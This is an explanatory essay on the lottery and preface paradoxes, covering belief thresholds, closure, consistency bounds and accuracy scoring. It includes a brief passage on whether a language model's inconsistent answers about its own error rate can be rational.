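# The lottery and preface paradoxes, and whether a language model's inconsistent answers can be rational

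## What are the lottery and preface paradoxes?

The lottery paradox and the preface paradox are two arguments in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. In each, a person who seems to make no mistake ends up with beliefs that cannot all be true. Philosophers had commonly thought this impossible because they assumed that inconsistent beliefs always involve a mistake. The American philosopher Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. The logician Makinson (1965) introduced the preface paradox in a three-page note, *The Paradox of the Preface*. He was then a graduate student at Oxford and had not heard of Kyburg's work.

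Philosophers still disagree about what the paradoxes show. Littlejohn (2024) argues that a thinker can rationally believe a set of propositions while knowing that they contradict one another. Lai, in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, argues that the rational beliefs in the preface case are not actually inconsistent.

### Belief, credence and the threshold

To believe something outright is to take it to be true. A woman who believes outright that the pharmacy closes at six plans her afternoon around that and, if asked, says that it closes at six, without giving a probability. Epistemologists also speak of credence, a degree of confidence in a proposition that runs from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The same woman may have a credence of 0.97 that the pharmacy closes at six and 0.6 that it will rain before then. She thinks rain is more likely than not,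 but she does not believe outright that it will rain. Credences are coherent when they obey the rules of probability, so a credence of 0.6 that it will rain requires a credence of 0.4 that it will not.

Outright beliefs have no numerical degrees, and the usual standards for them come from logic. A set of beliefs is consistent if all its members could be true together. A man who believes that his dentist's appointment is on Tuesday, that Tuesday is the 4th and that the appointment is on the 5th has inconsistent beliefs, although any two of them could be true together. Closure is the principle that anyone who rationally believes several propositions may rationally believe what they jointly entail, including their conjunction (the single proposition that joins them all with "and"). For example, someone who rationally believes that her keys are in her coat and that her coat is in the car may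 rationally believe that her keys are in the car. People routinely make such inferences, and mathematical proofs with many premises rely on them.

Outright belief and credence must be connected somehow. As Douven points out in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, we would think it utterly unreasonable for anyone to claim to believe something while thinking its negation more likely. The simplest proposal is a threshold. In *The Lockean Thesis*, Silva quotes the epistemologist Richard Foley's 1992 version, which says it is rational to believe a proposition if and only if it would be rational to have enough confidence in it for that confidence to amount to belief. Foley named this the Lockean thesis after some suggestive remarks in John Locke's *Essay*. If the threshold is a number *t*, the thesis says that it is rational to believe a proposition exactly when it is rational to have a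 credence in it of at least *t*.

Philosophers generally place *t* somewhere between 0.5 and 1 but disagree on its exact value, and some think it varies with the situation. Those who discuss the lottery usually have in mind a value close to but below 1. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, the woman's credence about the pharmacy is high enough, but her credence about the rain is not.

The words "exactly when" combine two claims, and the paradoxes bear on them differently. The first is that a high enough credence is sufficient for rational belief. The second is that it is necessary, so nobody can rationally believe a proposition if a high credence in it would be unreasonable.

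### Kyburg's lottery

Kyburg first presented the lottery paradox at a meeting of the Association for Symbolic Logic in 1959. He published it two years later in the middle of his book *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief*, where it was hard to find because the book had no index, as Makinson recalls in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012). John Venn had come close to the paradox in 1876. He wrote that someone who faces many improbable alternatives should disbelieve each one while admitting that one of them is true, though he did not work out what this meant for the logic of belief.

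Suppose a ticket-holder knows that a lottery is fair and has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Three individually attractive principles then lead to a contradiction. They are that high probability suffices for rational belief, that rational beliefs must be consistent, and that it is rational to believe whatever follows logically from one's rational beliefs (closure).

1. The ticket-holder's credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, which exceeds the threshold of 0.95. Since high probability suffices, it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose.
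2. Ticket 1 does not differ from the others in any way that matters, so it is just as rational to believe that ticket 2 will lose, that ticket 3 will lose, and so on up to ticket 1,000.
3. By closure, it is rational to believe the conjunction of those thousand propositions, which amounts to the claim that no ticket will win.
4. The rules of the lottery ensure a winner, so it is also rational to believe that some ticket will win.
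5. By closure again, it is rational to believe that no ticket will win and that some ticket will.
6. By consistency, it is never rational to believe such a thing.

The last two lines cannot both be right, so at least one of the three principles must go or admit exceptions.

The probability that the first *k* tickets all lose is 1 − *k*/1,000. For fifty tickets it is exactly 0.95, which still meets the threshold for belief. For fifty-one it is 0.949, which is below the threshold, although each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. For all thousand it is zero. Each added ticket lowers the probability by 0.001, but closure requires believing the conjunction however far its probability has fallen.

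Raising the threshold does not help, because a larger lottery creates the same problem. For a threshold of 0.9999, a lottery of 10,000 tickets is enough. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) makes the general point that inconsistency threatens however demanding the threshold is. When Kyburg retold the story in 1970, he used a million tickets, each with a probability of 0.999999 of losing, and remarked that if sheer probability is ever enough to warrant accepting a hypothesis, it is enough here.

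The derivation above uses only the weaker of two forms of consistency. Douven states the weaker form as a ban on believing an explicit contradiction, a single proposition of the form "*p* and not *p*". Without closure, the ticket-holder never arrives at such a proposition. She has 1,001 separate beliefs (a thousand about individual tickets, and one that some ticket will win), and each is reasonable by the Lockean standard. The stronger form bans any set of beliefs that cannot all be true, so her 1,001 beliefs violate it even without closure.

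According to Makinson's 2012 account, Kyburg remarked that the beliefs about the lottery contain no contradiction, though one can deduce a contradiction from them, and that this does not make them irrational. He wanted to abandon, or at least qualify, the principle of closure under conjunction. He called the insistence on applying it everywhere "conjunctivitis".

### Makinson's preface

Academic authors often thank their colleagues in their books and add that any remaining errors are their own. Makinson noticed that some also state that there are errors. His example was R. L. Wilder's *Introduction to the Foundations of Mathematics* (1952), whose preface absolves Wilder's advisers of "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". Makinson thought that taking the blame is mostly a social ritual, but that the admission that errors exist is often sincere.

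Call the statements in such a book *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. The author believes each of them. Readers and reviewers have sent him corrections to his earlier books, so he also believes that at least one statement in the new book is false. This last belief is the negation of the conjunction of *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, so he believes *n* + 1 propositions that he can see cannot all be true. Makinson commented that the author "is being rational though inconsistent". The same holds outside books. It would seem rash for a philosopher to announce that all his present views were correct, and it is sensible for him to expect some of them to turn out wrong, even though that expectation makes his beliefs inconsistent.

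Makinson's note doesn't use probabilities, a threshold or closure, but numbers help to show why the author's position is so natural. Suppose that the book makes 300 claims, that the author's credence in each is 0.99, and that the claims are independent, so that whether one is true has no bearing on the others. The expected number of errors is 300 × 0.01 = 3, and the probability that every claim is true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. So the author should be about 95 per cent confident that the book contains a mistake, while being 99 per cent confident of each claim in it. If the threshold is 0.95, the Lockean thesis makes it rational for him to believe each of the 300 claims and also the admission in the preface.

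With a threshold of 0.99, the author could still believe each claim, but the 0.951 probability of an error somewhere in the book would be too low for the author to believe there is one. The book would need at least 459 claims to reach that threshold. These figures also assume that the claims are independent. If they all relied on a single archive and were either all true or all false, the probability of a flawless book would be 0.99 rather than 0.049. Real books lie somewhere between these cases, which is one reason why Makinson's appeal to experience adds support that the multiplication alone does not provide. An author who has found mistakes in every earlier book has a reason to expect them in this one, whatever the exact dependence among its claims.

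Closure makes the author's position worse. If he may believe whatever his 300 beliefs jointly entail, he may believe that the whole book is correct, though he gives this a probability of only about one in twenty. In Silva's smaller example, twelve independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each have a conjunction with a probability of about 0.28, so closure would sometimes permit someone to believe something they can see is probably false. This conflicts with the necessary half of the Lockean thesis, on which rational belief requires high credence. The lottery, by contrast, first challenges the sufficient half, on which high credence is enough for rational belief, because its most suspicious step is the one from "ticket 1 will very probably lose" to "ticket 1 will lose".

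In 1965, Makinson tentatively suggested a way to soften his result. Saying that it is rational to believe *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and the preface too may mean that each belief is rational, or that the set is. On his suggestion, the story shows that each belief is rational, which he found surprising but not paradoxical, and the paradox arises when a reader mistakes this for a proof that the set is rational. He noted the unwelcome implication that, if the set is not rational, an author who wants a rational set of beliefs has to change some of them, although nothing is wrong with any of them individually. He did not say which ones the author should give up.

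### How the two cases differ

The two paradoxes have very similar structures, with the book's statements corresponding to lottery tickets and its errors to prizes. Several philosophers have still resisted treating the preface as a kind of lottery, and their reasons matter because a solution that works for one paradox may fail for the other.

One difference between the paradoxes is that a ticket-holder has only statistical evidence. Dana Nelkin, in a chapter of the volume that Douven edited, compares the belief that a lottery ticket will lose with her own belief that she will be in Munich next month. Airlines cancel flights and volcanoes erupt, so the chance that she will not get there is greater than the one-in-a-million chance that a given ticket wins. Yet she thinks it is rational to believe that she will be in Munich and not rational to believe that the ticket will lose. Her intentions,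 the steps she has taken and the receipt for her plane ticket support her belief about Munich. Only the odds support the belief about the lottery ticket, and Nelkin argues that odds alone never make a belief rational.

Nelkin's thesis is controversial. Most people will agree that the ticket-holder does not *know* that her ticket will lose, but many are reluctant to say that she cannot reasonably believe it. Even if the thesis is correct, it does not affect the claims in the body of the book in Makinson's example, because the author has checked sources or worked through proofs for each one. It might still apply to the preface, if the author's record of past mistakes is only a statistic about his books. Makinson thought the author was learning from experience, and the record is harder to dismiss than the odds in a draw because it concerns this author's own reliability.

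The tickets also differ from the statements because each ticket that loses makes the others more likely to win. If ticket 1 loses, the chance that ticket 2 wins rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 999, and once 999 tickets have lost, the last one is certain to have won. According to *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013), the epistemologist John Pollock held that the beliefs about individual tickets defeat one another collectively because they cannot all be true and nothing favours one over another, so none of them is justified. Applied to a book, the same rule would leave its author with no justified claims. Pollock treats the book differently because its statements are not negatively relevant to one another. Finding that the first fifty are correct does not make the fifty-first less likely to be correct, and may make it more likely by showing that the author is careful.

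*Probabilistic Acceptance* disputes that this marks the real boundary. Many American state lotteries and Canadian provincial lotteries support Kyburg's argument even though their tickets are independent. In a draw where each buyer receives a random set of numbers, one ticket's losing doesn't change the other tickets' chances. A winner is then very probable if enough people play, but not certain, which makes such a lottery much like a book with an admission of error in its preface. The argument doesn't require perfect symmetry either. In a biased lottery, where every ticket has a slightly different chance of winning, a believer who wanted to give up a single belief would have some reason to choose one ticket over another, but each ticket could still be very likely to lose.

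The paradoxes also differ in what the believer knows about her errors. In Kyburg's lottery, she knows that exactly one of her 1,001 beliefs is false, and she will learn which one when the draw takes place. Makinson's author does not know how many of his claims are false. On the figures above, there is about a 5 per cent chance that all the claims in the book are true, in which case his only false belief is the one in the preface.

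Looking back in 2012, Makinson found it valuable to have both paradoxes because each blocks an easy dismissal of the other. The lottery is exact, so the problem can't be blamed only on the vagueness of everyday talk about belief, and the preface doesn't use the probability calculus, so it can't be blamed only on peculiarities of that calculus. Makinson also observed that both paradoxes depend on scale. With a dozen tickets, it feels much less reasonable to believe the whole inconsistent set.

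### The ways out

Most replies give up one of four things: the threshold, consistency, closure or outright belief itself.

Some philosophers give up the threshold, denying that high credence short of certainty is enough for rational belief. Nelkin does this by ruling out beliefs based on statistics alone. Others set the threshold at 1, so that rational belief requires certainty. Kyburg had already replied in 1963 that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. Neither approach resolves the preface paradox by itself, because Makinson's argument does not use a threshold. Anyone who wants the author's beliefs to be consistent must still explain which of them he should not hold.

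Those who give up consistency allow a rational person to hold beliefs that she knows cannot all be true. Very few of them allow belief in an explicit contradiction, so they usually restrict closure as well. Philosophers first proposed giving up closure, but Douven reports that most of them later decided that this lost too much and tried to replace the Lockean thesis instead. The 300-claim book shows the appeal of dropping closure. The risk of error grows as claims are combined, and a principle that ignores this will eventually mislead. The drawback is that a person who believes the premises of a long argument, and sees that they entail its conclusion, may no longer be entitled to believe the conclusion.

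The remaining option is to drop outright belief and keep only credences, which leaves no beliefs to be inconsistent. Frank Ramsey described the result in a 1929 manuscript, before either paradox had a name. He wrote that we contradict ourselves if we assert several things and add that one of them is false, but that we can be nearly certain of each and also nearly certain that one is false. Credences of 0.99 in each of 300 claims and 0.049 in their conjunction obey every rule of probability, and so do credences of 0.999 that each ticket will lose and 1 that some ticket will win. This does not settle whether people, or scientists who have to publish findings, can manage without outright beliefs.

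The choice matters in practice for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Suppose a model answers 300 factual questions of a kind it gets right about 99% of the time. A user then asks whether it probably got at least one wrong, and it answers "yes". If the user takes that "yes" to mean that there definitely is an error, the 301 answers cannot all be true.

If rational belief has to be consistent, the model's inconsistency is a defect, and a developer could remove it by training the model to withhold many of its answers or to deny that it makes mistakes. If this kind of inconsistency is reasonable, it needs no repair, and withholding answers would make the model less useful, while denying mistakes would make it less honest. If we drop the notion of outright belief, the model's plain answers matter only as signs of confidence, and the developer should ask whether its confidence in each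 answer fits its confidence in the whole list.

This excuse would not cover every inconsistency. If a model gives one year for a person's birth in the morning and another in the afternoon, no long list of well-supported claims or record of past error explains the conflict. Even where the excuse might apply, it assumes that something in the model corresponds to belief or credence, and it is far from obvious that anything does.

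## Which inconsistent sets does a belief threshold allow?

A language model that gives two birth years for the same person contradicts itself with two statements, while Kyburg's ticket-holder needs 1,001 beliefs to contradict herself. Under the Lockean thesis, nobody with a threshold above one half can rationally believe both birth years, but the ticket-holder can rationally keep all her beliefs at any threshold up to 0.999. Simple arithmetic explains this difference and gives the size of the smallest inconsistent set that each threshold permits.

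### The smallest inconsistency

Take *n* propositions that cannot all be true. In every possible world (every complete way that things could be), at least one of them is false. Suppose that a person with coherent credences counts the false ones in each world and averages the counts, giving more weight to more probable worlds. No count is below 1, so the average is at least 1. This average is her expected number of false propositions, and she can also find it by adding up her credences that each proposition is false. If her credences in the propositions are *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, then

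(1 − *c*₁) + (1 − *c*₂) + … + (1 − *c*ₙ) ≥ 1.

When *n* numbers sum to at least 1, the largest of them is at least 1/*n*. So she gives at least one proposition a chance of 1/*n* or more of being false, and her credence in it is at most 1 − 1/*n*. She can believe all *n* propositions at threshold *t* only if this credence reaches *t*, which requires *t* ≤ 1 − 1/*n*, or equivalently *n* ≥ 1/(1 − *t*). The proof makes no assumption about how the propositions depend on one another.

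| Number of propositions that cannot all be true | Highest threshold at which one person can rationally believe them all |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |

A threshold above one half therefore excludes every contradictory pair. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) treats this as basic to threshold belief. The man's three clashing beliefs about his dentist's appointment cannot all meet a threshold above 2/3. At a threshold of 0.95, an inconsistent set that satisfies the Lockean thesis must contain at least twenty beliefs.

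Only propositions that contribute to the inconsistency count towards *n*. *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (Thimm 2015) gives an example with four formulas: *a*, *b or c*, *neither a nor b*, and *d*. The first and third contradict each other, so they cannot both have a probability above one half, and the other two formulas make no difference. Similarly, if an author gives one date for a battle on page 10 and another on page 200, the 298 other claims in her book do not excuse the contradiction. So *n* is the size of the smallest minimally inconsistent set among her beliefs, meaning a set that is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one member is removed.

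Makinson reached a similar criterion without a threshold. He suggested that a person may tolerate a known inconsistency when even the smallest inconsistent subset of their beliefs is large and removing the inconsistency would have serious drawbacks. He saw no principled cutoff for "large" and compared the question to the ancient puzzle about how many hairs a bald man may have. For a given threshold, the bound gives an exact cutoff, although the choice of threshold may be just as arbitrary.

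Computer scientists who measure how inconsistent a database is share the intuition that smaller inconsistent sets are worse. One measure that Thimm describes adds 1/*m* for every minimally inconsistent set of *m* formulas, so a contradictory pair adds 1/2 and a minimal set of a hundred adds only 1/100.

### Why a fair lottery is the limiting case

In a lottery where exactly one of twenty tickets will win, the twenty propositions "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on cannot all be true. Each has a probability of 0.95, or 1 − 1/20, and the members of an inconsistent set of twenty propositions cannot all have a higher probability than that. At least one member of such a set must be false, so the expected number of false members is at least 1. In the lottery it is exactly 1, because one proposition is false whichever ticket wins, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

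This count leaves out the belief that some ticket will win. If the ticket-holder includes it, she has 21 propositions, and the highest possible threshold rises to 20/21, or about 0.952. Her beliefs could all meet that threshold only if the draw had a 1 in 21 chance of producing no winner. Her certainty that the rules guarantee a winner lowers the highest threshold only slightly, to 0.95, and the difference shrinks as the lottery grows.

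Suppose the lottery is biased, so that one of the twenty tickets has a 0.1 chance of winning and the other nineteen share the remaining 0.9 equally. Each of the nineteen has about a 0.953 probability of losing, so at a threshold of 0.95 the ticket-holder believes that each will lose. She does not believe that the favourite will lose, which has a probability of only 0.9. Her beliefs are now consistent, but together with the rules they entail that the favourite will win, which she gives a probability of only 0.1. So consistency does not make it safe to believe everything that one's beliefs jointly entail.

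### How many claims a book needs

In the preface case, an author believes *n* claims and also believes that at least one of them is false, which makes *n* + 1 propositions. At a threshold of 0.95, the bound requires at least nineteen claims plus the admission of error. Few authors could reach this minimum, because each claim would need a probability of exactly 0.95 and no two claims could be false together. If the nineteen claims were independent, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability of at least one error would be about 0.62, and the author would need 59 such claims for it to reach 0.95.

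Suppose instead that the author's credence in each claim is 0.99, with the threshold still at 0.95. The number of claims she needs depends on how likely the errors are to occur together.

If the claims are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* claims is wrong is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This exceeds 0.95 once there are 299 claims, so it then becomes rational to believe that at least one is wrong.

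If at most one claim can be wrong, the probability of an error is *n* × 0.01, and 95 claims are enough. The author would be in this situation if she had copied her text from a flawless manuscript and knew that the printer had corrupted at most one line.

If the errors are perfectly correlated, adding claims doesn't make the book more likely to contain a mistake. For the author who relies on a single archive, that chance stays at 0.01, so she can rationally believe each claim but can't rationally believe that the book contains a mistake.

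The expected number of errors in a book does not depend on how the errors are related, so a book of 100 claims, each with probability 0.99, always has one expected error. The probability of at least one error does depend on how they are related, because it equals the expected number of errors divided by the average number in the worlds where there are any. If the errors exclude one another, a book with any errors has exactly one, so this book is certain to contain a mistake. If they are perfectly correlated, a book with any errors has 100, and the probability of at least one is 1/100. If they are independent, a book with any errors has about 1.6 on average, and the probability is about 0.63.

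Most real books contain clusters of claims that share a source. Suppose that an author takes ten claims from each of thirty sources, that each source is either entirely right or entirely wrong, and that the sources are independent. The probability that her book contains an error is then 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 0.26, compared with 0.95 for 300 independent claims. She would need 299 sources, and so 2,990 claims, to be justified in admitting an error in her preface. So if finding one mistake would lead an author to expect many more, she has less reason to believe that her book contains a mistake than its length suggests.

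The threshold also limits how many errors she can admit. Suppose she believes each of *n* claims and also believes that at least *k* of them are false. Her credence that there are at least *k* errors is then at least *t*, so her expected number of errors is at least *k* × *t*. Since she believes each claim, that number is also at most *n* × (1 − *t*). So *k* can be no greater than *n*(1 − *t*)/*t*. With 300 claims and a threshold of 0.95, she may believe that at least fifteen are wrong, but not that at least sixteen are. If she believes all of her claims and also believes that a tenth of them are false, no coherent credences can meet that threshold for all of these beliefs.

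### A test for any set of beliefs

A threshold allows an inconsistent set only if the set's smallest clash is large enough, but some sets that meet this condition are still ruled out. Suppose a committee of twenty will send two of its members to a conference, and someone believes of each member that they will go. Any two of these beliefs could be true together but no three could, so the bound would allow a threshold of up to 2/3. But exactly two of the twenty beliefs are true in every world, so their probabilities sum to 2, and at least one of them has a probability of 0.1 or less.

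A complete test has to consider the whole set at once. A set of beliefs is representable at *t* when some probability function gives every member a probability of at least *t*. To find the highest such *t*, write *p*(*w*) for the probability of world *w* and solve this problem:

Maximise *z*, subject to these conditions:

- every *p*(*w*) is at least 0, and together they sum to 1;
- for each belief, the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true sum to at least *z*.

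The set is representable at every threshold up to the maximum value of *z* and at none above it. Every condition is linear in the unknowns, so standard linear programming methods can find this maximum. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Logic of Parametric Probability* (2012) uses the same formulation to calculate how consistent a set of formulas is. Thimm describes a measure of inconsistency equal to 1 minus this maximum. It is 0 for a consistent set, 1/2 for a proposition and its negation, and 1/3 for the set containing *a*, *b* and *not both a and b*.

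In the dentist's appointment example, the man believes that the appointment is on Tuesday, that Tuesday is the 4th and that the appointment is on the 5th. At most two of these can be true in any world, so their probabilities sum to at most 2, and *z* cannot exceed 2/3. It reaches 2/3 if three worlds each have probability 1/3: one where the appointment is on Wednesday the 5th, one where it is on Tuesday the 5th, and one where it is on Tuesday the 4th. Each belief is true in two of these worlds, so each has probability 2/3.

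A person whose beliefs fail the test may find each bet in a set acceptable even though the set guarantees a loss. Such a set is called a Dutch book. Suppose the man claims to hold his three beliefs at a threshold of 0.7, and so will pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if a given belief is true. He pays $2.10 for the three bets and gets back at most $2, so he loses at least ten cents whatever the date of his appointment. If a set of beliefs is representable at *t*, no combination of bets bought on its members at price *t* can guarantee a loss. If it is not, a basic theorem about linear inequalities implies that some combination does. *Dutch Strategies Accuracy Dominance Lockean Beliefs and their Plannings* (2025) extends this reasoning to a person's plans for revising her beliefs.

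The test can be hard to run. A set of 300 logically independent claims has 2³⁰⁰ possible worlds, about 2 followed by ninety zeros, and the programme has an unknown for each. Thimm points out that the calculation is at least as hard as finding out whether a set of formulas can all be true, a standard hard problem in computer science. Some large sets are still easy because of their symmetry. For the book, we can assign a probability of 1/301 to the world with no errors and to each of the 300 worlds with a single error. Every claim then has a probability of 300/301, and so does the admission that something is wrong, so the set is representable up to about 0.997.

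Passing the test shows only that some coherent credences would permit the beliefs, and a particular person's credences may be different. The author who relies on a single archive has beliefs with the same logical form as any other author's, so they are representable at 0.95 if there are at least nineteen of them. But her own credence that there is an error is 0.01, which is below the threshold. Failing the test is more informative, because it means that no coherent credences would permit the beliefs. This difference matters for language models too, since collecting a model's answers is easier than finding out whether it has credences.

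### Which inferences remain safe

The Lockean thesis preserves part of closure. If one proposition entails another, the second is true in every world where the first is, so it is at least as probable. So whatever the threshold, someone who rationally believes that her keys are in her coat pocket may also rationally believe that they are in her coat.

A belief threshold can allow someone to believe each of two propositions but not their conjunction. Suppose her threshold is 0.9 and she has a credence of 0.9 in each proposition. The probability that both are true is 0.8 if they are never false together, 0.81 if they are independent, and 0.9 if they are always both true or both false. She may believe the conjunction only in the last case.

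*On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* states that, for threshold beliefs, closure under conjunction is equivalent to full closure. Any argument with several premises can be rewritten with their conjunction as its single premise, and whatever follows from a single believed premise is at least as probable as that premise, so it is believed too. Only the conjunction step can fail. The paper also links closure to consistency. If a person's beliefs are closed under conjunction, the conjunction of all of them has a probability of at least *t*, so it is true in some world and her beliefs are consistent. Consistent beliefs need not be closed, as in the biased lottery.

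Conjunction fails gradually, however. The probability that a conjunction is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that its members are false. Makinson therefore calls conjunction a "lossy" rule and compares it to image compression, which does little harm to a sharp picture when used only a few times. Combining five premises with probabilities of 0.99, or fifty with probabilities of 0.999, always gives a conclusion with a probability of at least 0.95, however the premises are related. By contrast, a single piece of new evidence can destroy a well-supported conclusion. Given the rules of the lottery, the probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, but it drops to 0 given the news that ticket 1 has won.

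Logicians have tried to list every rule for reasoning from uncertain evidence that is safe at all thresholds. According to Makinson, James Hawthorne proposed a list in 1996. It includes rules that let a reasoner infer whatever a conclusion entails, and conjoin two conclusions when the evidence makes one of them certain. It also includes the rule that if a conclusion is likely enough given each of two incompatible cases, it is likely enough given that one or the other holds. In 2007 Hawthorne and Makinson conjectured that the list was complete for rules with finitely many premises.

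Paris and Simmonds showed in 2009 that Hawthorne's list of rules is incomplete. One of their simplest counterexamples involves three mutually exclusive cases, such as three warehouses a parcel could have come from. Suppose the parcel is at least 95 per cent likely to arrive on Friday if it came from Leeds or York, and likewise for York or Hull and for Leeds or Hull. Then it is at least 95 per cent likely to arrive on Friday if it came from Leeds, York or Hull. Adding the three inequalities counts each warehouse twice, so halving the total gives the result. This rule is sound but cannot be derived from Hawthorne's list, and Paris and Simmonds needed an infinite family of further rules to complete the list.

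### What a lottery reveals about the threshold

The calculations so far start from a threshold and ask which beliefs it permits. In *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (1999), James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens also work in the other direction, inferring a person's threshold from her beliefs about lotteries. They build on Foley's treatment of the paradoxes and use different versions of each one to work out how outright belief relates to degrees of confidence.

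Suppose she knows that several lotteries are fair and that each has exactly one winner. She believes that ticket 1 will lose in a lottery with twenty tickets, but doesn't believe this of ticket 1 in a lottery with nineteen. If she follows the Lockean thesis, her threshold is greater than 18/19 (about 0.947) and at most 19/20 (0.95). She doesn't have to state a credence, because the probabilities follow from the rules of the lottery. A single large lottery can narrow this range. If she believes that the winner is not among the first fifty of 1,000 tickets but doesn't believe this of the first fifty-one, her threshold is greater than 0.949 and at most 0.95.

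We can learn less about a person's threshold from a preface than from a lottery. If an author believes each of 300 claims and also that at least one of them is wrong, her threshold can be anything up to 300/301, and her beliefs alone set no lower limit. To narrow the range, an observer would need to know how probable she thinks each claim is and how their errors are related. In a lottery, the rules settle both. But a lottery can be used to measure someone's threshold only if that person forms beliefs about tickets from the odds. Nelkin, who denies that odds alone can make such a belief rational, would not believe that any particular ticket will lose, however large the draw. An observer who assumed that she followed the Lockean thesis would wrongly conclude that her threshold was 1.

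Wheeler (2005), in *On the structure of rational acceptance*, objects that Hawthorne and Bovens provide only half of a solution to the paradoxes. He agrees that a theory must be able to represent the acceptance of propositions that are less than certain. But he thinks it must also supply a logical calculus in which whatever follows from rationally accepted propositions is itself rationally acceptable, and he argues that their framework does not. The demand is reasonable, since people need to know what they may infer from their beliefs as well as which beliefs they may hold. However, no calculus can meet it at a fixed threshold below 1 if "follows from" includes unrestricted conjunction, because the lottery paradox would return.

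## Why would it be rational to hold beliefs known to be inconsistent?

The Lockean thesis, which says one should believe whatever is probable above some threshold, permits some inconsistent beliefs, but this is a reason to tolerate them only if the thesis is true. An opponent can instead treat the inconsistency as proof that the thesis is false. Defenders of tolerance have therefore looked for arguments that do not assume it. Some argue from what people would lose by making their beliefs consistent. Others start from the idea that believers want truths and want to avoid falsehoods, and derive the threshold from that.

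### What consistency would cost

Over a year, each guest at a house writes an interesting fact in the visitor's book, and the host has good reason to believe every entry. The last guest, who has read the others, writes that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. Littlejohn (2024) discusses this variant of Makinson's preface in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?* He thinks the host may believe every entry, including the last, because each alternative has a problem. Refusing to believe the last entry would be dogmatic, since she trusts that guest as much as the rest. If she believed it and dropped a few earlier entries, she would have no reason to drop those rather than others. Dropping only the false entry would be ideal, but she can't tell which one it is. Believing nothing in the book would be an overreaction to a single error.

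Richard Foley, who named the Lockean thesis, objected in the 1990s that a ban on known inconsistency would make people too cautious, because they could safely believe only what was close to certain. David Christensen's *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) argues that if an author's beliefs had to be both consistent and closed under deduction, she would have to either give up well-supported claims or believe that her book was free of errors, even if every comparable book had turned out to contain some.

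This argument works by elimination, and its case against the arbitrary option is the briefest. People often choose without a reason between equally good things, such as identical cans on a shelf. If the host could make her beliefs consistent by dropping a single entry, with almost no loss, she might reasonably accept the arbitrariness. To judge this, we need a way to measure what she would lose.

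### Scoring beliefs by their truth

In his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe", the philosopher William James told anyone seeking knowledge to believe truth and shun error. These aims conflict, because believing more propositions means missing fewer truths but risking more errors, so a sensible policy has to weigh one aim against the other. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, and Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, do this by giving a true belief a score of *R*, a false belief −*W*, and a proposition that one does not believe 0. The score of a set of beliefs is the sum of its members' scores.

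Suppose a person has coherent credences, and her credence in a proposition is *c*. If she believes it, she has a chance *c* of scoring *R* and a chance 1 − *c* of scoring −*W*, so her expected score is

*cR* − (1 − *c*)*W*.

If she does not believe it, she scores 0. Believing is therefore better whenever *cR* is greater than (1 − *c*)*W*. Adding *cW* to both sides gives *c*(*R* + *W*) > *W*, so believing is better exactly when

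*c* > *W*/(*R* + *W*).

The result holds for sets of any size. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on one another, so she maximises her expected total by deciding about each proposition separately. She should believe everything in which her credence is above *W*/(*R* + *W*) and nothing in which it is below, and she may do either at exactly that value. This is the Lockean thesis, with a threshold set by the relative importance of truth and error. The threshold is 0.9 if a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, and 0.95 if it is nineteen times as bad. An exam that deducts marks for wrong answers but not for blanks sets a threshold in the same way, whether students or language models take it.

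Dorst requires *W* to be greater than *R*. A person who believes both that a coin will land heads and that it will not is right once and wrong once, so she scores *R* − *W* however it lands. If *R* were greater than *W*, she would score better by believing both than by suspending judgement (believing neither). If *R* and *W* were equal, the two options would score the same. According to Siscoe's *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes*, Richard Pettigrew calls scores conservative when *W* is greater than *R*, centrist when they are equal and radical when *W* is less than *R*. Conservative scores always give a threshold above one half.

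Suppose a fair lottery has twenty tickets and exactly one winner, and let *R* = 1 and *W* = 9. The ticket-holder gives each ticket a 0.95 probability of losing, which is above the threshold of 0.9. The table compares four sets of beliefs she might hold about the tickets.

| What she believes | Score if ticket 7 wins | Score if another ticket wins | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the twenty tickets will lose | 10 | 10 | 10 |
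| Nothing about any ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each ticket except ticket 7 will lose | 19 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Ticket 7 will win and each of the others will lose | 20 | 0 | 1 |

If she believes that every ticket will lose, she is right nineteen times and wrong once, so her score is 19 − 9 = 10. She knows that her beliefs cannot all be true, but she also knows that, whichever ticket wins, she will score higher than someone who suspends judgement about every ticket. This would hold even if the lottery were biased.

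Leaving out ticket 7 makes her beliefs consistent and lowers her expected score by only half a point. She scores higher if ticket 7 wins, which has a 1 in 20 chance, and one point lower otherwise. However, her remaining beliefs and the rules of the lottery entail that ticket 7 will win. If she draws that conclusion, as closure permits, her expected score falls to 1, because whenever another ticket wins she is wrong about both that ticket and ticket 7. So consistency alone lowers her expected score only slightly, provided she is willing to single out a ticket for no reason. If she insists on treating all the tickets alike, she has to suspend judgement about all of them, which lowers her score by ten points.

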